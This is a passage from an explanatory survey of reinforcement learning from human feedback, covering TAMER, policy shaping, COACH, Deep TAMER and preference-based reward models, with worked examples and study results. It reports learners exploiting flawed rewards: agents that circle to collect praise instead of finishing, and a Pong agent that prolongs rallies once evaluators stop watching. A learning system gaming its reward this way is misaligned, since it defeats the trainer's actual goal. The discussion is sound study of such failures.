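In the action-signalling model, feedback depends only on whether an action matches the target policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's feedback also depends on how the learner behaved before.

Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave on its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

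| Dog's earlier behaviour | What the detour meant | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | A decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People in all three groups judged the same step towards the same goal, but they tended to praise it if the dog had been doing worse before and to criticise it otherwise. Their judgements should not have differed between the groups if they were a fixed reward for that step or a fixed statement of whether it was correct.

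MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage is a good model of this kind of feedback, because it measures how much better an action is than what the learner would normally do. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of about +4 for a dog that nearly always takes the worst route, but about −5 once the dog nearly always takes the best one. The advantage of the best route falls towards 0 as the dog adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise less as learning goes on. Fatigue could also explain the decline, but not why one group praises a step that another criticizes. The researchers based a learning algorithm, COACH, on this interpretation.

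The results do not fit the advantage exactly. The alright dog always took the detour, so the detour's advantage was about zero for that dog, yet it received the lowest mean feedback. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, so their order may be due to chance. The trainers may also have been impatient with a dog that had made no progress in two rounds.

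Exact advantages would also rule out positive reward cycles. In a task where only reaching the goal matters and there is no discounting, the advantage of a step is the value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it. For a fixed policy, these differences add up to zero over a loop because it ends where it started, so criticism for moving away from the goal cancels the praise for approaching it. The teachers in the first dog experiment gave one loop more praise than criticism, a net +1.20, so people's comments seem to resemble advantages only roughly.

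### Choosing the discount factor

A designer cannot easily change what people mean by "good", but can choose how far ahead the learner looks. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that in nearly all earlier projects the learner looked only a short way ahead. The discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts, is rarely below 0.9 for hand-written reward functions. For human feedback, researchers had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so praise one second away counted about 13% as much as immediate praise.

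Knox and Stone suspected that positive reward cycles were the reason, because people praise more than they criticise. They looked at 46 trainers from earlier experiments with Tetris and a simulated car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative feedback, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise to programs that could not clear ten lines in a game.

In the mountain car task, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Knox and Stone fitted a separate reward model to each of 19 trainers' feedback, then trained new learners on these models with different discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 learners performed as badly as possible, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the learner collected more predicted praise per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. The trainers had originally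 taught a myopic learner, so they may have given feedback that suited it.

A second experiment avoided this problem by having people train each learner live with the discount factor under test. The task was to guide a simulated robot through a grid of 30 positions to some water, which took at least 19 steps. The researchers analysed data from 42 trainers, whose learners used discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference from the group with a discount factor of 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and at 1 but not at 0.7, though each group had only 7 to 10 people.

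The researchers then searched the reward model learned from each trainer for positive reward cycles and found at least one for 35 of the 42 trainers, or 83.3% (the paper's preview of its results gives 86.6%). A learner that maximised return at $\gamma = 1$ would never finish the task with any of these 35 reward models. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback had also created cycles, so giving mostly negative feedback often did not prevent them.

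The few people who succeeded in training learners with high discount factors gave much more criticism than those who succeeded with myopic learners. One trainer in the $\gamma = 0.9$ group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Some people may therefore adapt to a reward-maximising learner, unlike the teachers of the virtual dogs. But the pattern could also arise if nobody adapted and only trainers who were strict from the start succeeded.

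Making all the feedback negative would remove the cycles, because the learner would do best to finish quickly. Knox and Stone reject this solution because it works only if every way of finishing is a success. For example, a robot car that lost points at every step could do best by crashing immediately.

### Letting the task continue

Cycles are rewarding in these tasks partly because reaching the goal ends all further praise. Knox and Stone tried removing this drawback in a new version of the grid task. Reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, where it could receive more praise.

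Suppose the agent in the earlier example returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. If every step forward earns +1, completing the route repeatedly is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100, about twice the 49.7 the agent gets from cycling. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward in a task that never ends does not change which policy is best, so a general tendency to praise does no harm. Continuing the task does not help if the trainer praises backward steps as much as forward ones, because cycling is then also worth 100.

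Knox and Stone analysed data from 107 trainers on the continuing task. The group with $\gamma = 0.99$ had the highest rate of full success, although the differences among discount factors below 1 were not significant. They describe this as the first successful case of non-myopic learning from a human trainer's rewards.

### What a myopic learner misses

A myopic learner avoids positive reward cycles in any task because it never accepts a worse judgement now to get more praise later. It is also simpler to build, since it only has to predict how the trainer would judge each action and choose the action with the best predicted judgement. It suits feedback that people mean as a comment on the action they have just seen. Myopia can also be a safeguard because it removes the incentive to earn approval through long plans that the evaluator does not understand.

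The drawback of myopia is that the evaluator has to judge individual steps and cannot simply convey the goal. Suppose the robot's trainer gives +1 when it reaches the water and nothing before that. At $\gamma = 0$, this teaches the robot only the last of the 19 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is still worth about 0.83 at the first step, so the whole route is worth taking. The trainer of a myopic robot also has to know which steps are good, rather than just recognise a good result.

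Knox and Stone tested whether successful robots had learned the goal or only a route. For each robot that had reached the water five times in the continuing task, they blocked the route it had learned and left a longer one open. Of the 19 robots trained with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, 9 still reached the water, compared with 1 of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower values. When the researchers instead started the robots at 10 positions off the best route, 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the water from all 10. Robots with lower discount factors did worse, though they may have had less practice in those places.

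The success at $\gamma = 0.99$ depended on a small grid, where the learner could update the value of every position about 40 times per step. Larger tasks have too many states for this, so a learner has to concentrate its updates on states close to its current one. When Knox and Stone tried such a learner on the continuing task, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the original learner. They suspect that general praise was again the cause. The learner initially gave every position a value of 0, so places where it had already received praise had higher values than unexplored ones, and it stayed near them. They advised using myopic learning in applications and continuing to study non-myopic learning for its potential.

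Short-sighted learning is one alternative to maximising praise. Another is an action-signalling learner, which treats approval as a comment but can still infer something about the goal, depending on its prior. Ho and colleagues tested two such learners. One gave equal weight to all 2,592 possible policies on the grid, so it learned nothing about other tiles from feedback about one. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself, so feedback in one place could change what it did elsewhere. But this prior initially led the learner to treat the path as valuable in itself, when it was only the way to the house, and people took longer to teach it than the learner without these assumptions.

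## Algorithms that learn directly from approval

TAMER, policy shaping and COACH all treat a trainer's feedback as an evaluation of what the learner has just done, and none of them sums feedback into a return. TAMER interprets the feedback as a score for the action, policy shaping as a possibly mistaken judgement of whether the action is right, and COACH as a measure of how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. The difference matters when a trainer stops praising an action and starts criticising it, as people tend to do once a learner has improved.

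### TAMER predicts the feedback

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone introduced it in *TAMER* (2008) for tasks that leave a person time to respond between actions, and extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

The learner builds a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

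$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

In Knox and Stone's version, a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each action, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. When the trainer gives feedback $h$, the learner corrects its weights in proportion to its error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(h - w\cdot\phi(s,a)\bigr)\,\phi(s,a)$$

Suppose a Tetris program has a single feature, the number of gaps a falling piece leaves beneath it. The weight starts at 0 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The program drops a piece that leaves two gaps, and the trainer presses the negative key ($h = -1$). The weight falls to −0.2, so the program now predicts feedback of −0.6 for any placement that leaves three gaps, even on a new board. This generalisation is the main reason to fit a model instead of storing a score for every position.

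If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights don't change. She might be indifferent, but she may also have looked away, or stopped responding because she is satisfied.

The learner does not try random actions, which Knox and Stone found unnecessary in many tasks when the trainer is critical. Each time she punishes an unwanted action, the learner predicts less approval for it, until another action has the highest prediction and the learner tries that instead. This fails if the trainer does not know about a good action, since she has no reason to criticise the one the learner already prefers.

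TAMER chooses each action based only on the predicted feedback for that action, because its designers expect the trainer's feedback to reflect the action's likely consequences. An attentive trainer can also respond within seconds, which makes credit assignment much easier than with a coded reward that comes only at the end of a task. The learner only has to work out which of the last few actions the trainer was judging.

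### Allowing for reaction time

In Tetris this is easy, because the program places less than one piece per second. But in the mountain car task, the learner acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a trainer sees something good and presses a key.

Knox and Stone's solution is to divide the feedback among recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. They assume a probability density $f$ for the delay between an action and the response to it. An action that lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds before the key press gets the credit

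$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

and the credits add up to 1. Nobody can respond in less than about 0.2 seconds, so the density is zero up to that point. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

If the trainer presses the key just as a 150-millisecond step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The learner then averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and applies the same update as before to the average. Some credit always goes to the wrong action, but Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm because the method spreads the feedback over neighbouring steps instead of assigning it all to one.

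### Fast learning, low ceilings

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. They had two practice runs, and Knox and Stone reported results from the third. By the third game of that run, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for methods that learn from the game's score without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Highest average | Games needed to reach it |
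|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning yet | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | No learning yet | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning yet | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The best of these methods eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. TAMER therefore suits tasks that allow few failed attempts, and is a poor choice when the program can play thousands of games overnight in a simulator.

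The early lead is also a little smaller than the table suggests. Another version of relational reinforcement learning reached about 42 lines in its third game, but its designers rejected it because it could no longer do so by the fifth. Counting games also leaves out what the trainers brought, including their practice and their knowledge of Tetris.

The mountain car results were closer. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 attempts, and the researchers treated the first car as practice. They compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, TAMER did better than the 3-attempt version throughout. It beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, then did about equally well. Cars with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with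 the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Policy shaping counts votes

TAMER has no explicit way to represent a trainer's mistakes. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues designed Advise, the algorithm in *Policy Shaping*, to allow for them. It treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one in that state, and assumes that the evidence is correct with probability $C$.

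Suppose an action has received $r$ approvals and $d$ disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of that record is proportional to $C^r(1-C)^d$. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^r C^d$. With no prior reason to favour either possibility, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r - d$$

Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals matters. With a reliability of 0.8, two approvals and no disapprovals give a probability of $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94, and so do five approvals and three disapprovals. At a reliability of 0.55, two net approvals raise the probability only to 0.60, and it takes 14 to reach 0.94. At 0.5, the feedback is no better than chance and doesn't change the probability.

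Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has a single best action in mind. Evidence for one action then counts against the others, and the probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{b \neq a}\Delta_b}$$

Advise can combine the trainer's feedback with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a coded reward. Each source gives a probability that an action is best. The learner multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the trainer's feedback makes one of two actions 94% likely to be right, but experience with the coded reward makes it only 30% likely, the learner chooses it about 87% of the time. As the algorithm gains experience, its estimates become firmer and can outweigh those based on the trainer's feedback.

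Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger, and compared it with three methods that convert feedback into reward values. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant no better than the same learner without a teacher and 1 was the maximum. When the teacher judged every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while the best alternative scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher responded to half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but not on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

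Griffith and colleagues had to tune the three alternatives by hand for each game, for example by setting how many points an approval was worth. When they enlarged the Frogger board without retuning, all three alternatives stopped helping, but Advise still helped. Advise needs only an estimate of the teacher's reliability, which does not depend on the size of the game. A low estimate wasted good feedback, and a high one sped up learning in these tests, though the researchers warn that a high estimate can lock in a wrong action when feedback is rare.

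A simulated teacher makes errors at random, at a rate the researchers choose, and its feedback always concerns the action just taken. Real people's errors aren't random, and their feedback can come late, a problem Griffith and colleagues left for later work. Zhang and colleagues report that Cederborg and others validated the method with human trainers in 2015. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extended the method to deep neural networks, where it matched or beat the alternatives on average, again in simulation.

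### COACH moves the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) after finding that people's feedback resembles an advantage. Actor-critic algorithms, a common family in reinforcement learning, already use estimated advantages to adjust a policy. The policy is the "actor", and the "critic" estimates the advantage from a coded reward. COACH has no model of the trainer and uses the trainer's feedback directly in place of the critic's estimate.

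If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $f$ for the feedback, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)$ makes the action more likely. The learner moves them in that direction after praise and in the opposite direction after criticism. Dividing by the action's current probability corrects for the learner getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

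If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule climbs to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The rule also works when the trainer is generally lenient. Averaged over the actions the policy might take in a state, the update is proportional to $\sum_a f(a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)$. If she adds the same bonus $k$ to her feedback on every action in that state, the sum changes by $k\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A bonus that would create positive reward cycles for a reward-maximising learner has no effect on COACH on average, although it can make individual updates more erratic.

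### A detour praised, then criticised

The virtual dog from MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment shows how the algorithms differ. It can walk through the forbidden green squares, take a long detour around them, or use the short safe path. Suppose a trainer praises the detour twice while the dog usually walks through the squares. Later, when she expects better, she criticises the detour three times. The table shows how this feedback changes TAMER's prediction for the detour (with a step size of 0.5) and policy shaping's probability that the detour is right (with a reliability of 0.8).

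| Feedback on the detour so far | TAMER's prediction | Policy shaping's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| + | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| + + | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| + + − | −0.13 | 0.80 |
| + + − − | −0.56 | 0.50 |
| + + − − − | −0.78 | 0.20 |

TAMER's prediction for the detour turns negative at the first criticism, because each update closes half the gap between the prediction and the latest feedback. A smaller step size would make the change slower. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they recommended models that can adapt to changing feedback. In this example, TAMER needs the trainer's standards to change. Once the trainer has praised the detour, the dog repeats it every time. It tries the short path only after criticism has lowered the prediction for the detour below the prediction for the short path, so the trainer has to start criticising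 while the dog is still mediocre.

Policy shaping does not allow for a change in the trainer's standards. It treats the detour as right or wrong all along, so some of the feedback must have been mistaken. Early approvals count as much as later disapprovals, and the trainer has to cancel them one by one. If she had praised the detour ten times, she would have to criticise it ten times just to return the probability to 0.5. Praising the short path is quicker. With three net approvals for the path and none for the detour, the odds favour the path by 64 to 1.

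COACH needs neither explanation, because an advantage changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the dog goes through the squares 90% of the time and takes each of the other two routes 5% of the time. The policy stores a preference for each route, as the thermostat's did, and the step size is 1. Praise for the detour then raises its probability from 5% to about 24%. It also raises the short path's probability from 5% to about 9%, because the probability lost by the route through the squares is divided between the other two. Later, when the dog takes the short path 90% of the time, one criticism of the detour cuts its probability from 5% to below 1%. Both signals are useful, and the criticism doesn't have to outnumber the earlier praise.

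The choice of algorithm therefore depends on how the trainer behaves. According to Zhang and colleagues, MacGlashan and colleagues' tests with synthetic feedback showed that convergence depends critically on whether the feedback matches the algorithm's assumption about it. Zhang and colleagues add that the kind of feedback people give varies between tasks and trainers, and that instructions can change it. They suggest an algorithm that infers a trainer's habits as it learns, or one that works whatever those habits are.

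### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions, such as moving forward or turning. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller.

At that speed, a single press has to affect many past actions. COACH first shifts the feedback back by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. It also keeps a running record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace:

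$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly the record of old actions fades. For rewards of +1 and −1, the researchers used 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit in less than half a second. For +4 they used 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve it, so the large reward could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour. They applied the feedback directly to the robot's action preferences, and the robot learned faster than when they followed the gradient of the probabilities.

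The robot learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried, each in less than two minutes:

- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- turning away from the ball when it was far and backing off when it was near
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

For the last of these, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lure it to the cylinder and giving +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

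TAMER learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball, but neither of the ones that combined earlier lessons. It also tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones. The researchers traced this forgetting to TAMER treating feedback as a score, and built a case in which it happened every time. They first taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward, and to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward. If TAMER had learned to predict, say, 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single +1 would pull the prediction for staying down towards 1, leaving moving with the higher prediction. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

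This demonstration is good evidence that COACH can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera, but weaker evidence that it is better than TAMER. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, a strategy that COACH supports and TAMER does not. The researchers also designed the image features by hand around the colours of the two objects.

### From hand-made features to images

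In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network, which removed the need for hand-made features. They tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*, in which a player positions a figure, releases the ball and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. The learner's only input was the last two screens, a total of 51,200 pixel values.

A network of that size would normally need far more feedback than one person can give. Warnell and colleagues reduced the amount needed in two ways. They first used screens from random play to train a network to compress each pair of screens into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct them. The trainer's feedback then only had to train a small network on top. The learner also stored every judgement and repeatedly learned from the stored ones, making about ten of these updates for every four new judgements.

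They changed how the learner uses delayed feedback too. TAMER adjusts its predictions so that their weighted total over the recent steps matches the feedback. Deep TAMER compares the feedback with each recent step separately:

$$\ell = c\,\bigl(\hat H(s,a) - h\bigr)^2$$

where $c$ is the step's credit, calculated from an assumed delay as before.

Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh learner for 15 minutes. On average, the learners passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes. By the end, all nine learners had at least matched their trainers, and six had beaten them. The learners' average score also exceeded that of a professional game tester. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same 15 minutes. In earlier work, such algorithms scored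 between 35 and 70 out of 270 even after days of training.

Human feedback has an advantage in *Bowling* because the game gives points only after the pins fall, while a person can see immediately what went wrong. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, but their result shows that a learner can outperform its trainer, at least when a task is easier to judge than to perform.

The assumed delay between an action and its feedback affected how well the learners did. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues had spread credit evenly over delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds, so more than half of it went to actions taken 2 to 4 seconds before the feedback. A curve that Knox and Stone had suggested for reaction times gave those actions only about 1% of the credit, and learners that used it did worse.

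Storing old feedback also has a drawback when standards change. If a trainer praises an action early on and later criticises it equally often, repeated training on all of her judgements pulls the prediction towards their average, 0. New feedback still has an immediate effect, but the old praise stays in the store.

### Limits of live training

All these methods need one person's full attention while the learner acts. Deep TAMER's trainers gave roughly one judgement per second for 15 minutes to teach a game with four actions. A task that needed a hundred times as much feedback would take one person 25 hours at that pace.

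The designer also has to guess how long people take to respond, which depends on the task. Knox and Stone assumed at most 0.6 seconds for the mountain car, while the *Bowling* trainers took up to 4 seconds. If the result of an action appears only minutes later, this approach doesn't help, because a window long enough to include the action would also include thousands of irrelevant ones. Knox and Stone left such tasks for later work, along with those in which the trainer cannot always see the learner.

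In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) tested TAMER and COACH on five tasks with several stages, such as going to a table and then to a fridge. The simulated robot moved around a room of 25 squares with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. Neither algorithm learned any of the tasks, even though both had a record of which objects the robot had already visited, so that they could tell the stages apart.

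Wang and colleagues got much better results by treating feedback as evidence about the whole task. Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate tasks, each a logical formula such as "eventually reach the table". Each judgement that contradicts a candidate counts against it, and the robot chooses actions that would be correct under about half the remaining candidates, so that every judgement is informative. The trainer teaches simple tasks first, and the algorithm combines them into candidates for harder ones. In a study with 20 people recruited online, more than 60% of those who taught each mission succeeded, by the researchers' measure. But the comparison with TAMER and COACH is uneven, because the new algorithm started with a model of how its actions would move the robot and a ready-made set of formulas to choose from.

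The same experiments measured how often ordinary trainers make mistakes, which is rarely measured. Of 14,505 judgements, 4,739 (32.7%) were wrong according to the formula for the task. In policy shaping, that corresponds to a reliability of 0.67, so two net approvals would make an action only 81% likely to be right, and four would be needed to pass 94%.

Random mistakes of this kind only slow the learner down, but some were systematic. In one task, the robot was supposed to start at the fridge and stay there. When it started somewhere else, some people praised it for approaching the fridge. More feedback from the same people would only have made policy shaping assign a higher probability to the wrong actions.

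### Asking for less, or for something richer

Later methods keep the trainer but change her task. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which the trainer watches a program learn from a coded reward and intervenes only to block catastrophic actions. A second program learns from her interventions to block such actions itself. Zhang and colleagues compare this method to TAMER combined with a coded reward but without the praise.

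Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, asked trainers for a reason along with each judgement. The trainer marks an action as good or bad and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter, such as a stop sign when the right action is to brake. Software that detects and tracks objects does much of the drawing. The algorithm then makes copies of the image with everything else blurred and trains the learner to act the same way on all of them. On a simple taxi game and four Atari games, it needed over 30% fewer human judgements. The trainer does not have to respond live, because the learner plays several games before the trainer judges a recording.

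Guan and colleagues returned to policy shaping's view that feedback indicates whether an action is right, regardless of the learner's current policy. In their method, "good" means that no other action is better. A trainer who praised the dog's detour only because it was an improvement would therefore mistakenly teach the learner that no other route was better.

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the trainer watches replays of complete attempts by a simulated robot and scores each attempt from 0 to 10, rather than judging single actions. She can look back at similar attempts and correct earlier scores if her standards have changed, which none of the live methods allow. Because she sees the whole attempt before scoring it, there is no need to estimate her reaction time.

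The algorithm has to work out which steps in an attempt earned the score, so it trains a reward model on the differences between scores, then uses standard reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted return. Twenty scored attempts provide 190 pairs to learn from, and a large difference in score counts as stronger evidence than a small one. In tests on simulated walking and object handling, Liu and colleagues' method needed less feedback than one that asks for comparisons. But a program calculated the scores in those tests from the true reward, and a person watching the same replays would score them less consistently.

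## Training against a learned model of human judgement

Live training works when a learner needs only minutes of feedback, but many learners need far more practice than anyone can watch. In the Atari experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues, each agent played for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours at the speed of the clips that evaluators saw. For each agent, evaluators compared 5,500 pairs of clips, with each clip lasting about 1.7 seconds. They watched about 5 hours of play, roughly half a percent of the total, and a reward model fitted to their choices scored the rest.

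### The training loop

Three processes run side by side in Christiano and colleagues' system, and none waits for the others:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from recent behaviour. For each pair, an evaluator chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or says that she can't tell.
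3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

At first the policy acts at random, so the evaluator compares clips of a robot flailing. One clip may still show the robot falling in a slightly better direction, which gives the reward model something to learn. As the policy improves, the clips show better behaviour, and the reward model learns finer distinctions from the evaluator's choices.

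To save the evaluator's time, the system tries to select informative pairs. It trains three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, uses each model to predict the evaluator's choice on many candidate pairs, and shows the evaluator the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This disagreement was only a rough guide to which comparisons would help, and on some tasks selecting pairs this way worked less well than picking them at random.

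### Turning choices into scores

The reward model gives each step of a clip a number, and the clip's score $R$ is the sum. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Each clip gets a strength of $e^{R}$, and its chance of being the evaluator's choice is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}} = \sigma(R_1-R_2)$$

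Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})$$

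If the model scores the first clip 1 point higher and the evaluator chooses it, the loss is 0.31. If she chooses the other clip, the loss is 1.31 and the resulting update is 2.7 times as large. Suppose 73% of evaluators choose the first clip. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.58 with a gap of 1, and 0.66 with a gap of 2, so training moves the gap toward 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one clip over the other, which is only indirect evidence of how much better they think it is.

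Because each choice covers a whole clip, the model must also solve the credit assignment problem by learning from many comparisons what the preferred clips have in common.

Evaluators also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. If the clips' scores differ by 10 and the evaluator presses the wrong key, the loss is 10, and a few such mistakes can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that evaluators choose at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(R_1-R_2)+0.05$. The loss from a single mistake is then at most about 3.

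Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that comparisons can only identify differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. In a game that can end early, though, adding 10 would reward the agent for playing longer. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by treating all play as one continuous episode, but their main reason was that the end of an episode could reveal the task. They blacked out the on-screen score for the same reason.

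### Backflips, robots and games

The 900 comparisons for the backflip took an evaluator less than an hour. The robot, a single leg called Hopper, practised for about 70 hours of simulated time and learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The same method taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a driving agent in the game *Enduro* to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves. They could only judge the results by watching, because none of these behaviours had a reward function to measure success.

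To measure performance numerically, they chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and used it only to score the result. Most of the evaluators were contractors, who were given a short written guide to good behaviour in each task. The researchers also trained agents with a simulated evaluator, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task told evaluators to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

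The seven Atari games were harder. With simulated comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, learned more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and never caught up on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. Human comparisons mostly worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. They failed on *Qbert*, where the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. DeepMind's blog post about the study, *Learning through human feedback*, also lists *Breakout* as a failure.

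In *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained on human preferences beat the one that the same algorithm trained on the game score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so it learns very little from the score, whereas evaluators preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing.

These results show that a reward model trained on a small sample of judgements can be used to teach an AI system a goal. They are weaker evidence of how well human feedback compares with a true reward, because each result from human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

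The study also compared different forms of feedback. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the clips' true numerical scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Replacing clips with single frames made each comparison much less useful.

### When the evaluator stops watching

In another experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents did much worse. On *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

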